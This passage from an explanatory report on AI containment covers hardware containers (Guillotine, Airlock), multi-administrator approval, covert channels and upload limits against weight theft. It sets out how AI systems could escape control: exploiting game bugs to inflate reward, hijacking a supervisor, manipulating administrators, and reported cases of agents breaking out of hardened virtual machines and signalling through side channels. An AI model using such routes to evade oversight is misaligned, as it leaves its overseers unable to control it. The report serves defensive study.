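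A proof about a program also assumes that the hardware runs the program correctly. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip could flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. A program can use this effect to change data it has no permission to write, without executing an instruction to write there. A correct proof that the program respects its permissions would not prevent this. The same problem applies to a container that relies on verified hypervisor code.

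Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the proofs to the hardware and build devices that detect tampering. This shrinks the gap, because a proof about a chip rests on assumptions about its materials, and those rest on physics that scientists have tested far more thoroughly than any software. But someone still has to confirm that the chip in the machine matches the design in the proof, as with the parts in Jones and Bowersox's data diode.

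Proofs also take a lot of work. Researchers spent roughly 20 person-years and wrote about 200,000 lines of proof to verify seL4, an operating-system core with about 8,700 lines of code. Progress in AI could largely remove this objection, since AI systems can write proofs and a simple program can check them. It would help much less with the other objections, because somebody has to judge whether the world model and the specification match the real world, and a checker can't determine that from the proof.

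Proof-checking gates are most convincing for software and for machines whose surroundings engineers already understand. They could protect a container, a power grid or a fermentation tank, but they offer much less protection against a document that persuades its reader or a protein whose effects nobody can calculate.

### Limits that bind any agent

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, write that even a superintelligence will have to operate within the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They hypothesise that engineers can build reliable safeguards based on those limits, but they do not claim that any defence would be perfect.

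Some work on AI containment borrows its method from security engineering. The method begins with primitives, basic building blocks that rest on mathematics or physics, such as a cipher or a Faraday cage. Protocols combine the primitives, and practices keep the protocols usable by people. A threat model specifies what the attacker can do, so that engineers can define "secure enough".

In one thought experiment, Alice sends Bob a message while a superintelligence called AIvan tries to read it. AIvan's powers grow in stages, from finding stored keys to discovering new physics. At each stage the defenders add another layer of protection. They take the keys offline, shield the equipment, adopt ciphers designed to resist quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad.

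A one-time pad is a list of random digits that only Alice and Bob have. To send a digit m, Alice adds the next digit k from the pad and transmits only the last digit of the sum, c. If AIvan intercepts a 7, the message could have been 0 with a pad digit of 7, or 1 with a pad digit of 6, and so on through all ten possibilities. Exactly one pad digit fits each message, and all pad digits are equally likely, so

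P(c | m) = 1/10 for every m,

and by Bayes' rule

P(m | c) = P(m).

The intercepted 7 by itself contains no information about the message, so AIvan learns nothing from it, and greater intelligence would not help. This requires the pad to be truly random and as long as everything Alice will ever send. She can use each digit of the pad only once, and she has to get the pad to Bob without AIvan seeing it.

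Most encryption offers weaker protection than this. An ordinary cipher uses a short key, so the message is recoverable in principle, and its security depends on the belief that recovering it would take too much computation. Mathematicians have not proved this for any cipher in common use. In early December 2026, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026), the US National Security Agency warned that discoveries by AI developers threatened some current encryption. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other companies backed the government's call for a quick move to ciphers designed to withstand quantum computers. The security of those ciphers is also unproven. Of the limits that Vermeer and Heitzenrater rely on, those from information theory are the firmest, while a better method could overcome those based on computational difficulty.

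They also consider whether AIvan could get around these safeguards by persuading somebody to reveal the message or the keys. They describe people as side channels, meaning ways to bypass a security protocol without breaking it. They answer that persuasion is uncertain and risks discovery, particularly if several people have to agree before anything happens.

This can be a strong defence. Suppose three officers must all approve the release of a key, and AIvan approaches them one at a time. Each has a 10 per cent chance of giving in, a 45 per cent chance of refusing and reporting the approach, and a 45 per cent chance of refusing and keeping quiet. If AIvan stops at the first refusal, it succeeds with probability 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent. The chance that somebody reports it is

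0.45 + 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.01 × 0.45 ≈ 0.50.

AIvan is about 500 times as likely to be exposed as to succeed. But this assumes the officers react independently and recognise an attempt at manipulation. If all three read the same plausible forgery or rely on the same AI adviser, a single manipulation could work on all of them.

### Safeguards that already fail against people

Critics of the RAND argument object that ordinary people have already defeated many of these safeguards. Stuxnet crossed an air gap. A Faraday cage stops radio waves but does not stop the technician who walks in and out of it. Spies and criminals usually get around good encryption by stealing a key or deceiving someone who has one. If these measures fail against human attackers, there is little reason to expect them to hold by default against something much more intelligent.

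The objection is strong against whole systems, but it doesn't apply to the mathematical limits themselves. An attacker can't decrypt a message protected by a correctly used one-time pad without the pad, so attackers look for a pad that someone has used twice, or bribe the recipient. A mathematical limit can close one path but has no effect on the others. Designers of a container still have to find all the other paths, which Lampson thought almost impossible for a complex system, and a superintelligence would be better at finding them than the designers.

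Vermeer and Heitzenrater could reply that they only promise to make the attacker's task harder, slow it down and make it easier to detect. The extra time helps if people can use it to respond. The critics point out that repeated security reviews and upgrades take years, so the approach depends on AI improving slowly enough for the defenders to keep up.

The designs discussed so far put the barrier around the AI, whereas the RAND approach can also put barriers around whatever an AI might attack, such as a water supply or a weapons laboratory. A considerable advantage is that this would also protect against a criminal who used an AI deliberately, or an AI whose weights anyone could download. The disadvantage is that there are far more targets to defend than the one container a laboratory might have. A country has thousands of power stations, factories, food suppliers and hospitals, and most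 of their owners have no plans to prepare for a superintelligence.

If a hostile AI spread widely, there might be no good way to stop it. In another RAND paper, Vermeer examined drastic measures, such as shutting down the internet or using special-purpose AI programs to hunt the rogue one, and found that none of the existing tools seemed likely to be reliable. He concluded that a shutdown would severely disrupt society and would probably be incomplete, because the internet has many redundant routes. The hunting programs are speculative and might escape control themselves.

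### Yampolskiy's case for uncontrollability

Yampolskiy, who designed the stepped confinement protocol, has since argued that the broader control problem has no solution. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) defines this problem as how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He thinks developers can at best hope for "safer AI", which he considers not good enough when a failure could mean extinction.

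Part of Yampolskiy's case is that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest much in solving it, yet nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that people can control a superintelligence. This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes success, but the lack of a proof that control is possible does not make it impossible. Yampolskiy himself quotes Yudkowsky's warning that a claim that safe AI is impossible covers every design anyone could ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it.

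He also argues directly that full control conflicts with safety. He distinguishes four kinds of control and illustrates them with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop.

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place |
| Aligned | Works out that the passenger wants a toilet, and drives to a rest stop |
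| Delegated | Takes the passenger to a gym without any order, because exercise would do him good |

A car that follows its passenger's orders literally is dangerous. Versions that rely more on their own judgement are safer, but they leave the passenger with less control. At the end of the scale, the passenger may be perfectly safe but has no control at all. Nobody can therefore have both complete control and complete safety, though most people would be content with a car that pulls over at the first safe place.

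Another of his arguments is that an AI under explicit control cannot comply with the order "Disobey!", because it would disobey the order by obeying it and obey it by disobeying. This paradox proves that no machine can carry out every order a person can phrase. It has almost no bearing on safety, since a machine that ignored such orders and followed all the others would be about as controllable as anyone could want.

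Yampolskiy concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that simple programs are fully controllable, such as one that plays noughts and crosses, whose code anyone can verify. He reasons that a method for the worst case would also handle easier ones, and that developers will have to face the worst case eventually. But even if the worst case has no solution, a laboratory may still be able to contain a system somewhat more capable than its staff, which is all that many containment proposals aim to do.

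His claim that partial safety is worthless depends on how long a risk lasts. A constant 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year adds up to a 63 per cent chance over a century. Any constant risk, however small, makes catastrophe almost certain in the end. But if a 1 per cent annual risk halved every decade, the total over all future time would stay below 20 per cent, because

10 × 1% × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 20%.

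A 20 per cent risk would still be terrible. But it matters a great deal whether safeguards improve over time, and a proof that the risk can never be zero does not settle whether they do.

### Whether containment must come first

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, has argued that containment must come before alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that agree with human interests. He uses "containment" more broadly than Yampolskiy or Bostrom. In his 2023 book, it covered the ability to monitor, limit, control and, if necessary, shut down a technology. By 2026 he was using it to mean the ability to set boundaries on an AI system, restrict its independence and enforce those restrictions.

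His clearest statement was a post on X on 7 January 2026. "You can't steer something you can't control," he wrote, according to NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control*. He complained that people often mention containment and alignment together although "they're not interchangeable or a package deal." *Microsoft AI CEO*, a news article from the same month, also quotes him: "Containment has to come first—or alignment is the equivalent of asking nicely."

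Suleyman's other statements usually require both containment and alignment, without ranking them. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he wrote that people would have to contain and align a self-improving AI "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity", and that nobody he had met could give a reassuring account of how to do it. He recommended AI for particular fields such as medicine, which he thought would be easier to contain and align. He told Bloomberg that both were "necessary prerequisites" and "red lines" for releasing superintelligent tools, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*.

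On 30 November 2026 he stressed alignment instead. The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) quotes him as telling the news site Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it". This is compatible with the January post, because containment can come first without being sufficient. But readers of that post might have inferred that a good enough container would make it acceptable to build a superintelligence that nobody could align, and his later statement rules that out.

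Putting containment before alignment makes sense for testing, as Babcock and colleagues argued, but less sense for research. Nobody has built a container that would reliably hold a superintelligence, and if alignment work had to wait for one, developers might achieve neither. Suleyman has also taken on the hardest version of the problem. He said in 2025 that Microsoft was pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025).

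In a joint statement at the end of November 2026, which Portfolio summarises, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI warned that an AI perfectly aligned with human goals could still exceed human control if it went far beyond human understanding. They proposed adjustable limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and want developers to show that the necessary safeguards are in place before crossing each new threshold.

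## Guillotine and Airlock: containers enforced by hardware

A program that checks an AI's actions is no use if the AI can rewrite or bypass it. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) tried to set out what a container would have to guarantee before researchers could safely test an AI they didn't fully understand.

Their example is an AI that plays Super Mario Brothers and aims only for a high score. Human players have found bugs in the game that let them run their own code, which could set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number the game can store. To the AI, such a bug would just be another feature of the game. If the software that reports the score can represent larger numbers than the game can, the AI could score even higher by breaking into the computer that runs the game. It would then have escaped two restricted environments and earned an enormous reward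 each time.

Babcock and colleagues list six requirements for a container:

1. The AI has no inputs or outputs that its developers did not intend. It can't send radio signals, read deleted files on the disk or leave information for a later test.
2. Logs and debugging tools show what the AI actually computed, and the AI can't choose what they show.
3. Tripwires work reliably, and the AI can neither remove them nor examine them closely.
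4. Developers can repeat a test with the same inputs and get the same result.
5. After a test, developers can return the hardware to its original state. The AI must therefore never be able to rewrite firmware, the software built into devices such as disk drives.
6. Tests that run at the same time, or on the same hardware, can't communicate with each other.

No software available in 2016 met all six, according to Babcock and colleagues. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computing for modern AI, were a particular problem because they shared memory with the host computer but lacked an ordinary processor's protections. *The AGI Containment Problem*, slides from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that a container should run only the code its developers want. Otherwise, an AI might exploit a bug in its own software, for example by working with a number that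 one of its components handles incorrectly.

Babcock and colleagues expected that developers could build a container by layering existing techniques and adding a few new parts. They graded containment by how much it burdens the developer. "Light" containment is about as much trouble as using an ordinary software library, while "heavy" containment, such as restricting the AI to a few multiple-choice questions, severely limits the AI's usefulness. They also separated mechanism from policy. A container can enforce rules about whom the AI may communicate with, but developers have to choose the rules.

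### Separate processors for the model and its supervisor

Guillotine, by Mickens and colleagues, is one of the heavier containment designs. It assumes that the trained model is itself the attacker and will study its container for a way out.

In an ordinary virtual machine, the guest program and the hypervisor, the software that supervises it, take turns on the same processor core. The core keeps traces of recent work, such as data in its cache, and a model running as the guest can sometimes use them to infer what the hypervisor was doing. Guillotine therefore runs the model and the hypervisor on separate cores with separate caches and memory.

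The supervisor's cores have wires to the model's, and can pause the model, read or change its memory, run it one step at a time, or cut its power. The model's cores have no wires to the supervisor's memory, so inspection works in only one direction. As in a data diode, the wiring enforces this rather than a software rule.

The model still has to communicate, and it does so through ports that the supervisor controls. If the protein-designing AI wanted to look something up in a database, the request would take four steps:

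1. The model writes its request in a small region of memory that both sides can reach.
2. It signals a supervisor core. The hardware limits how often it can do this, so it can't overwhelm the supervisor with signals.
3. The supervisor reads the request and, if it is acceptable, contacts the database itself.
4. The supervisor writes the result in the shared region and signals the model.

The third step is the most vulnerable, because the supervisor has to read whatever the model has written. If the supervisor mishandled a malformed request, the model might be able to take control of it. Mickens and colleagues therefore want the supervisor to be as small as possible. The model manages its own cores and memory, so the supervisor doesn't need the complicated code that an ordinary hypervisor uses to share a processor among several guests. They recommend proving the remaining code correct, as researchers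 did for the seL4 operating-system kernel.

Guillotine also puts GPUs behind ports. This deals with the problem from 2016, but the supervisor must handle every request for the hardware that does most of the model's computation. Mickens and colleagues accept that Guillotine would make models more expensive to run, but they have not built it, so the added cost is unknown.

The supervisor can also lock the model's memory so that the model cannot add or alter executable code. This is meant to prevent the model from rewriting itself to become more capable. But the model can still run new programs if the approved code includes an interpreter, which reads a program as data and carries out its instructions. An agent built to write software would be almost useless without an interpreter.

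### Isolation levels that only tighten

Guillotine has six levels of isolation.

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Standard | The model uses its ports under the normal checks |
| 2. Probation | The supervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or keeps more detailed logs |
| 3. Severed | The model can't use any port, but stays switched on for inspection |
| 4. Offline | Power goes off, and machinery disconnects the network and power cables |
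| 5. Decapitation | Machinery damages the cables, so people have to replace them |
| 6. Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the installation |

The supervisor software can move the system to a stricter isolation level on its own, but only the control console, a separate machine that the administrators operate, can move it to a looser one. The console and the supervisor's cores exchange regular "heartbeat" messages. If either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline, so a model that disabled its supervisor would lose power. The system also goes offline if the supervisor fails an internal check.

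At the first three levels, the supervisor software restricts the ports. If the model took control of that software, the one-way rule would still stop it from lowering the official level, but it might be able to send data out while the console showed "severed". The administrators could be confident of stopping it only at level four or above, where the cable is disconnected. Going offline also cuts power to ordinary working memory, erasing contents that investigators might have wanted to read.

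Mickens and colleagues expect the model to try to manipulate the administrators, so they require seven. Five must agree to relax isolation, but three are enough to tighten it.

An adversary who wanted to relax isolation would have to win over five of them. One who wanted to prevent tightening would have to leave no more than two willing to vote for it, which also means winning over five. In general, if there are n administrators and tightening takes t votes, the number needed to block it is

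n − t + 1 = 7 − 3 + 1 = 5.

If each administrator independently had a 10 per cent chance of giving in, the chance that at least five would do so would be about 0.018 per cent. If a simple majority of four were enough, the chance would be about 0.27 per cent, or 15 times as high.

Getting isolation relaxed is harder than preventing it from being tightened, because five people have to vote to relax it. To prevent tightening, the adversary only needs five people to do nothing, and a model that appeared to behave well could achieve this without persuading anyone. That is a good reason to let the software tighten isolation without a vote.

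The drawback of this bias towards safety is that any three administrators can shut the system down and keep it down, since the other four are too few to restart it. A research laboratory could probably tolerate that, but a hospital that relied on the model could not, unless it had another way to do the same work.

All of this is useful only if something detects that the model is misbehaving. Mickens and colleagues leave the misbehaviour detector as a "black box" that receives observations and returns a verdict, and they count it among the parts that must work correctly. They describe several kinds of suitable detector, including some that watch the model's internal activity and interrupt a computation that enters a dangerous region, and others that screen prompts and answers. Guillotine gives the detector excellent access and protects it from interference, but this does not establish how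 often the detector would be right.

A container protects people only if developers use it. Mickens and colleagues want laws that require potentially dangerous models to run on Guillotine and reduce legal liability for companies that comply. Regulators could check compliance remotely by attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of what software it is running. They would also send inspectors to look for tampering and for extra equipment that the model had persuaded a technician to install. Schneier (2025), in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, saw the point of the work as technical enforcement, which many proposed AI safety policies lack.

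### Airlock's two virtual machines

Guillotine needs processors that nobody makes, but *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a container for agents that needs only protections processor companies have already designed. The work is a response to the sandbox breaches of 2026.

Most agent sandboxes include a supervisor program that decides which files and websites the agent may use. The supervisor often relies on the same operating system as the sandbox. An agent that escapes the sandbox and takes over that operating system may be able to change the supervisor's rules and edit its log.

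Airlock puts the agent and the supervisor in two confidential virtual machines. Like an ordinary virtual machine, a confidential one protects the host computer from its guest, but it also protects the guest from the host, because the processor keeps the guest's memory private even from the host's operating system. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent may completely control its own virtual machine and that the host may be helping it. Even then, neither the agent nor the host could read or change what is in the supervisor's machine.

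The agent's machine has no network card or disk of its own. It has one connection for network traffic and one for files, and the supervisor's machine serves both. Firmware in the processor prevents the agent's machine from sharing memory with anything else, and nobody can change that restriction while the machine is running.

Suppose the protein laboratory used Airlock and its agent tried to consult a public enzyme database. A small program in the agent's machine would intercept the request and pass it to the supervisor. The supervisor would check the address and the type of request against the laboratory's rules, then make the connection from its own machine and relay the data. If the database required a password, the agent would have only a fake one, and the supervisor would substitute the real one. An agent that had taken over its machine could bypass the small program and forge a request,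 but the supervisor would still check it the same way.

File access works in a similar way, with a one-way rule like Guillotine's. The supervisor's machine loads a basic set of restrictions before the agent's machine starts. Users can then add restrictions for a particular agent, but they can't loosen the basic ones.

Airlock extends OpenShell, an open-source program for running agents in sandboxes. NVIDIA (2026) promotes OpenShell as part of a broader safety platform and argues that agents need the kind of isolation that made web browsers safe, where each page runs in its own sandbox.

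### A log the agent cannot rewrite

The supervisor's machine also logs the agent's file operations and network connections. Each record contains a short digital fingerprint of the one before, so if anyone altered an old record, it would no longer match the fingerprint stored in the next. The machine regularly copies the records to Microsoft's cloud service, into a ledger that accepts new entries but never changes or deletes old ones.

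The ledger is a one-way gate in time. If the agent took over the supervisor's machine, it could write false records from then on, but it couldn't change those already in the ledger. The supervisor's machine sends records of file operations about every two seconds, so an attacker might erase the last few before they are sent. It doesn't open a new encrypted web connection until the ledger has confirmed the record, because data can't be recalled once it has left. When the agent is idle, the log still gets a heartbeat entry every ten seconds, so an investigator can tell an idle agent from a log that has stopped working.

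The log summarises the reading and writing of each open file in a single record, and it leaves out incoming data and the agent's own calculations. It would show that the agent contacted the enzyme database at 3.15, but not necessarily what the agent learned or why it asked.

### What the prototype cost

Abdollahi and colleagues designed Airlock for Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, but they couldn't buy a processor that supported it. They used an emulator to check that the software worked and measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a cheap development board. The board imitates the protected environment in software, so the speeds are approximate, and the tests don't show whether real chips would keep the agent in. The security analysis is based on the design, and nobody tested the prototype with an agent instructed to escape.

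They ran 12 tasks six times each with ordinary OpenShell in a single virtual machine, and six times with Airlock.

| Average time | Ordinary OpenShell | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s |
| Work on the local machine | 15.5 s | 20.7 s |
| One use of a local tool | 1.04 s | 1.28 s |
| Whole task, with the outside ledger | not tested | 95.0 s |

Airlock made the whole task 7 per cent slower and the local work 33 per cent slower. The ledger added another 4 per cent, almost entirely because each task opened about 15 encrypted connections, each of which waited a quarter of a second for confirmation. Data transfer slowed the most, and was 51 to 70 per cent slower between the two machines than between two programs on the same machine. Most file operations were at most 14 per cent slower, although writes that had to reach the disk before the program continued took 2.5 times as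 long.

The 7 per cent is a rough figure because agents don't do the same task in the same way twice. The disk-heavy tasks finished 4 per cent sooner with Airlock because the agent happened to take fewer steps. The overall slowdown also looks small partly because the agent spent over 70 per cent of its time waiting for the model. If the model ran twice as fast, the extra 5.2 seconds of local work would make the task about 10 per cent longer. Most companies would probably still accept such a slowdown for an agent with access to valuable data. In Babcock and colleagues' terms, Airlock is light or medium containment.

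The model in these tests was GPT-6.1 Sol, which ran on OpenAI's computers and communicated with the agent over the internet. Airlock therefore contained the agent's tools and the code it ran, but not the model. Guillotine is meant to contain the model itself. A customer's copy of Airlock would not prevent any harm a model could do from inside its developer's data centre.

NVIDIA sells a system that, like Guillotine, puts the supervisor on separate hardware. Its security software, Sentry, runs on a BlueField-4 processor, which handles a computer's network traffic and sits on the agent's only path to the model (NVIDIA, 2026). Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) reports NVIDIA's own claim that Sentry can isolate and stop an agent within milliseconds. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest moving Airlock's supervisor to this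 kind of processor, as long as the agent has no other way out.

### What each design has to trust

| | Guillotine | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Possible attackers | The model | The agent, everything in its virtual machine, and the host |
| Trusted hardware | New processors with separate cores, and the kill switches | Arm's processor and its firmware |
| Trusted software | A small, formally verified supervisor and the misbehaviour detector | The supervisor's entire virtual machine, including Linux |
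| Trusted people | At least three of the seven administrators | The user who writes the rules |
| Not covered | How to recognise misbehaviour | Physical attacks, interruptions of service, some covert channels, and harmful use of permitted services |

Airlock's reliance on Linux is a significant weakness. Any one machine uses only part of the Linux kernel's tens of millions of lines of source code, but even that part is far more than anyone has proved correct. Airlock compensates by giving the agent very few ways to reach that code. The agent would need to find a flaw in how the supervisor's machine handles files or network traffic, but one such flaw could be enough.

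Both designs fail if the hardware doesn't work as its makers claim. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that software alone could extract a root secret used for attestation from the first generation of AMD processors with a comparable protection. Someone with such a secret might be able to forge a statement that a machine was running the approved container. Airlock uses a different company's technology, but it also relies on the manufacturer's claims about its hardware.

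Neither design completely removes covert channels. In Airlock, the agent's machine must still interact with the host in a few ways, and a host helping the agent could read a message from the values or timing of those interactions. The machine and host also share physical components, and each can detect when the other is using them. Guillotine goes further by giving the supervisor its own cores and memory, separate from the model's. But two models on the same machine might still share components that would let them signal to each other.

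Recent tests suggest this is a practical problem. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company had used its own agents to look for weaknesses in its containers. The agents escaped from hardened virtual machines and found ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the agents communicated through side channels in the hardware, but found no route to the internet that they could easily use without its monitors noticing. OpenAI has since fixed several of the flaws and added checks for agents that try to collaborate, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

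The 2016 requirement that tests stay isolated from each other is therefore still hard to meet. Tests are also hard to reproduce, at least when the agent relies on a remote model and takes a different number of steps each time. Researchers have made much more progress on trustworthy logs. Guillotine's supervisor can read the model's memory without going through the model, and the agent cannot access Airlock's ledger.

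### Permitted requests that do harm

Guillotine and Airlock both aim for what security engineers call complete mediation, in which every request must go through a check. This doesn't ensure that the check correctly distinguishes good requests from bad ones.

Suppose the protein laboratory lets its agent order DNA from a synthesis company. The supervisor checks that the order goes to the right address, in the right format, from the right account. An order for a useful enzyme and an order for a toxin would be identical in all three respects. If f(x) stands for whatever the rule examines in a request x, and

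f(enzyme order) = f(toxin order),

then the rule has to allow both or block both. It makes no difference how securely the hardware enforces the rule.

The supervisor could also examine the sequence and block known toxins, but a new protein would pose the same difficulty for it as for a formal safety specification.

Hiding the laboratory's password from an agent stops the agent from stealing it, but the agent can still spend the laboratory's money, because the supervisor adds the password to every order that the rules permit. For this reason, Abdollahi and colleagues exclude the misuse of authorised services from their guarantees. They also exclude cases where a permitted service passes messages on to others, since the supervisor sees only the first step.

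Two requests can also be harmless separately and harmful together. For example, the agent may need to read a file of confidential results and post questions on a public forum. A supervisor that judges each request by itself would allow both, and the agent could then post the results on the forum.

Information-flow control partly addresses this. The system labels the file as confidential and gives the same label to anything the agent produces after reading it. The supervisor then refuses to send labelled data to a public address. Abdollahi and colleagues see this as a complement to Airlock, which doesn't track labels. But labels spread, and after a morning's work nearly everything the agent writes may depend in some way on a confidential file. The laboratory must then either block it all or let a person remove labels by hand. Labels also wouldn't distinguish the toxin from the enzyme.

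NVIDIA's comparison with web browsers has the same limitation. A browser's sandbox keeps a malicious page from reading the rest of the computer, but it doesn't stop a fraudulent page from asking for a bank password or the user from typing it in. Browser makers had to add separate warnings about suspicious sites, and these are sometimes wrong.

People can't review an agent's requests one by one. The busiest run in Airlock's tests involved about 236,000 file requests. At one second each, a person would need about 65 hours to review a task that takes an agent a minute or two. NVIDIA's Sentry uses other AI models to classify an agent's communications, which is fast enough but makes safety depend on those models classifying correctly. OpenAI has also moved towards automatic monitoring. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain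 highly capable models, and reports that it now monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools.

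## Limits on data leaving the machines that hold model weights

Guillotine and Airlock need a check that can distinguish good requests from bad ones. A much cruder check, which counts the bytes that leave and stops the output when there are too many, may be enough to protect a model's weights. This is because a large model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights, whereas a typical answer is a page or two of text.

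The protein-designing AI is an extreme case. A sequence of 100 amino acids holds 432 bits, or 54 bytes. If the model's weights filled 2 terabytes (two trillion bytes), copying them out would take about 37 billion sequences. At 1,000 sequences a day, that would take about 100,000 years.

In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt proposed that developers cap the total data their servers can upload. Because model weights are so large, even an attacker who completely controlled the servers could not get the weights out. The cap would not protect emails or source code, which are small enough to leak quickly. It is relatively simple to enforce, because the device that enforces it doesn't have to understand the data.

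### How long a copy would take

If a copy of the weights has size S, the limit is B per day, and an attacker can use a fraction f of the outgoing data, the copy takes

T = S / (f × B) days.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. At 10 gigabytes a day, an attacker who used the entire link would need 200 days to copy it. Developers often compress models to four bits per parameter, with some loss of quality. An attacker who accepted that loss would need to move only half a terabyte, which would take 50 days.

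An attacker who used the entire link would also leave no room for customers' answers, and somebody would notice. Suppose checks on the outgoing text let the attacker use only 0.5 per cent of it, or 50 megabytes a day. The full copy would then take 40,000 days, or about 110 years.

| Daily limit | Share the attacker can use | Full copy (2 TB) | Four-bit copy (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB | 100% | 200 days | 50 days |
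| 10 GB | 0.5% | 110 years | 27 years |
| 500 GB | 100% | 4 days | 1 day |
| 500 GB | 0.5% | 2.2 years | 200 days |

The limit has to cover the whole data centre. If 10,000 servers each had a separate limit, an attacker who controlled them all would need only 200 megabytes from each.

A developer can also use the formula to choose a limit. If it expects to discover any intruder within a year and wants to protect even a four-bit copy of 500 gigabytes, it can let out at most 500/365 gigabytes a day, or about 1.4. At 2 kilobytes per answer, that allows about 700,000 answers a day, enough for a research laboratory but far too few for a popular chatbot.

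### Anthropic's egress controls

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it first applied when it released its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's policy requires these protections for models that could significantly help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 was such a model, but applied the protections as a precaution.

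ASL-3 includes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Many are established good practice, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the weights. Anthropic singled out the egress controls, which limit outbound data, as more specific to protecting weights.

These limits slow the theft of model weights and help detect it. If unusual use of bandwidth suggests that someone is copying the weights, security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had compromised much of its other security would find it very hard to remove the weights before being detected. The announcement gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. Anthropic reported that, as a side benefit, the work forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems and how.

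### RAND's five security levels

The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five levels of protection by the attackers that a system at each level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level institutions, in most of their standard operations |
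| SL5 | The most capable of those institutions, in most of their top-priority operations |

The wording for SL5 is more cautious, describing a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop such attackers. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, the report identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking a developer. A high security level would require protection against more than a few of them.

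According to SecurityWeek, the report called for separate, completely isolated networks and for hardware that decrypts the weights only internally. It estimated that the necessary measures could take five years, and said nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers. Developers were far from this kind of isolation. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a leader of a group working on SL5 said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops.

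### A draft standard for Level 5

That group, the SL5 Task Force, is a non-profit project that wants AI laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first draft of the group's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March. Security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though according to the draft this does not imply endorsement. The standard is meant to protect against an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

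The draft has two nested boundaries. The outer one surrounds a network with no connection to the outside world, where researchers work and AI models run experiments. Within it, "Weight Enclaves" contain the most sensitive weights and the machines that need them. Each enclave must fit in one facility and runs only code that the laboratory has tested and signed.

Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues want this limit to hold even if an attacker gets past every other safeguard undetected. They suggest processing outputs inside the enclave before sending them, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning and keeping only its answer. In their draft, they state that the limit relies on models being much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and they require other controls where this is false. They leave the specific limits as an open question.

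The draft does not require a data diode at the enclave's boundary, and mentions one-way hardware only in text reproduced from an existing US government standard. A diode would block either the prompts going in or the answers coming out, whereas a rate limit keeps the link two-way but slows one direction.

The limit slows the owner's transfers as much as a thief's. A laboratory that trains one model at several sites has to keep the copies consistent, and sending 2 terabytes through a link limited to 10 gigabytes a day would take 200 days. For larger transfers, Thiergart and colleagues require people to carry encrypted drives between sites. They concede that this may make training across sites infeasible, but speculate that some kinds could work with one exchange a day.

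The design suits its main use case, a laboratory whose models mostly do AI research for the laboratory itself, because few outputs need to leave the machines. It is much less suited to a company that sells answers to the public.

The SL5 draft is only a proposal, but NIST, the US government's standards agency, is working on the same problem. NIST (2026) scheduled a talk on the draft and another on a RAND standard for SL3 at a July workshop. In August it was consulting on its own recommendations for AI data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

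### Checking that the model wrote the answer

A company with millions of customers can't set a very low limit on outgoing data, so it has to reduce the share of its traffic that an attacker could use. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this. It assumes that an attacker controls the server that runs the model and can alter the model's answers to carry stolen data.

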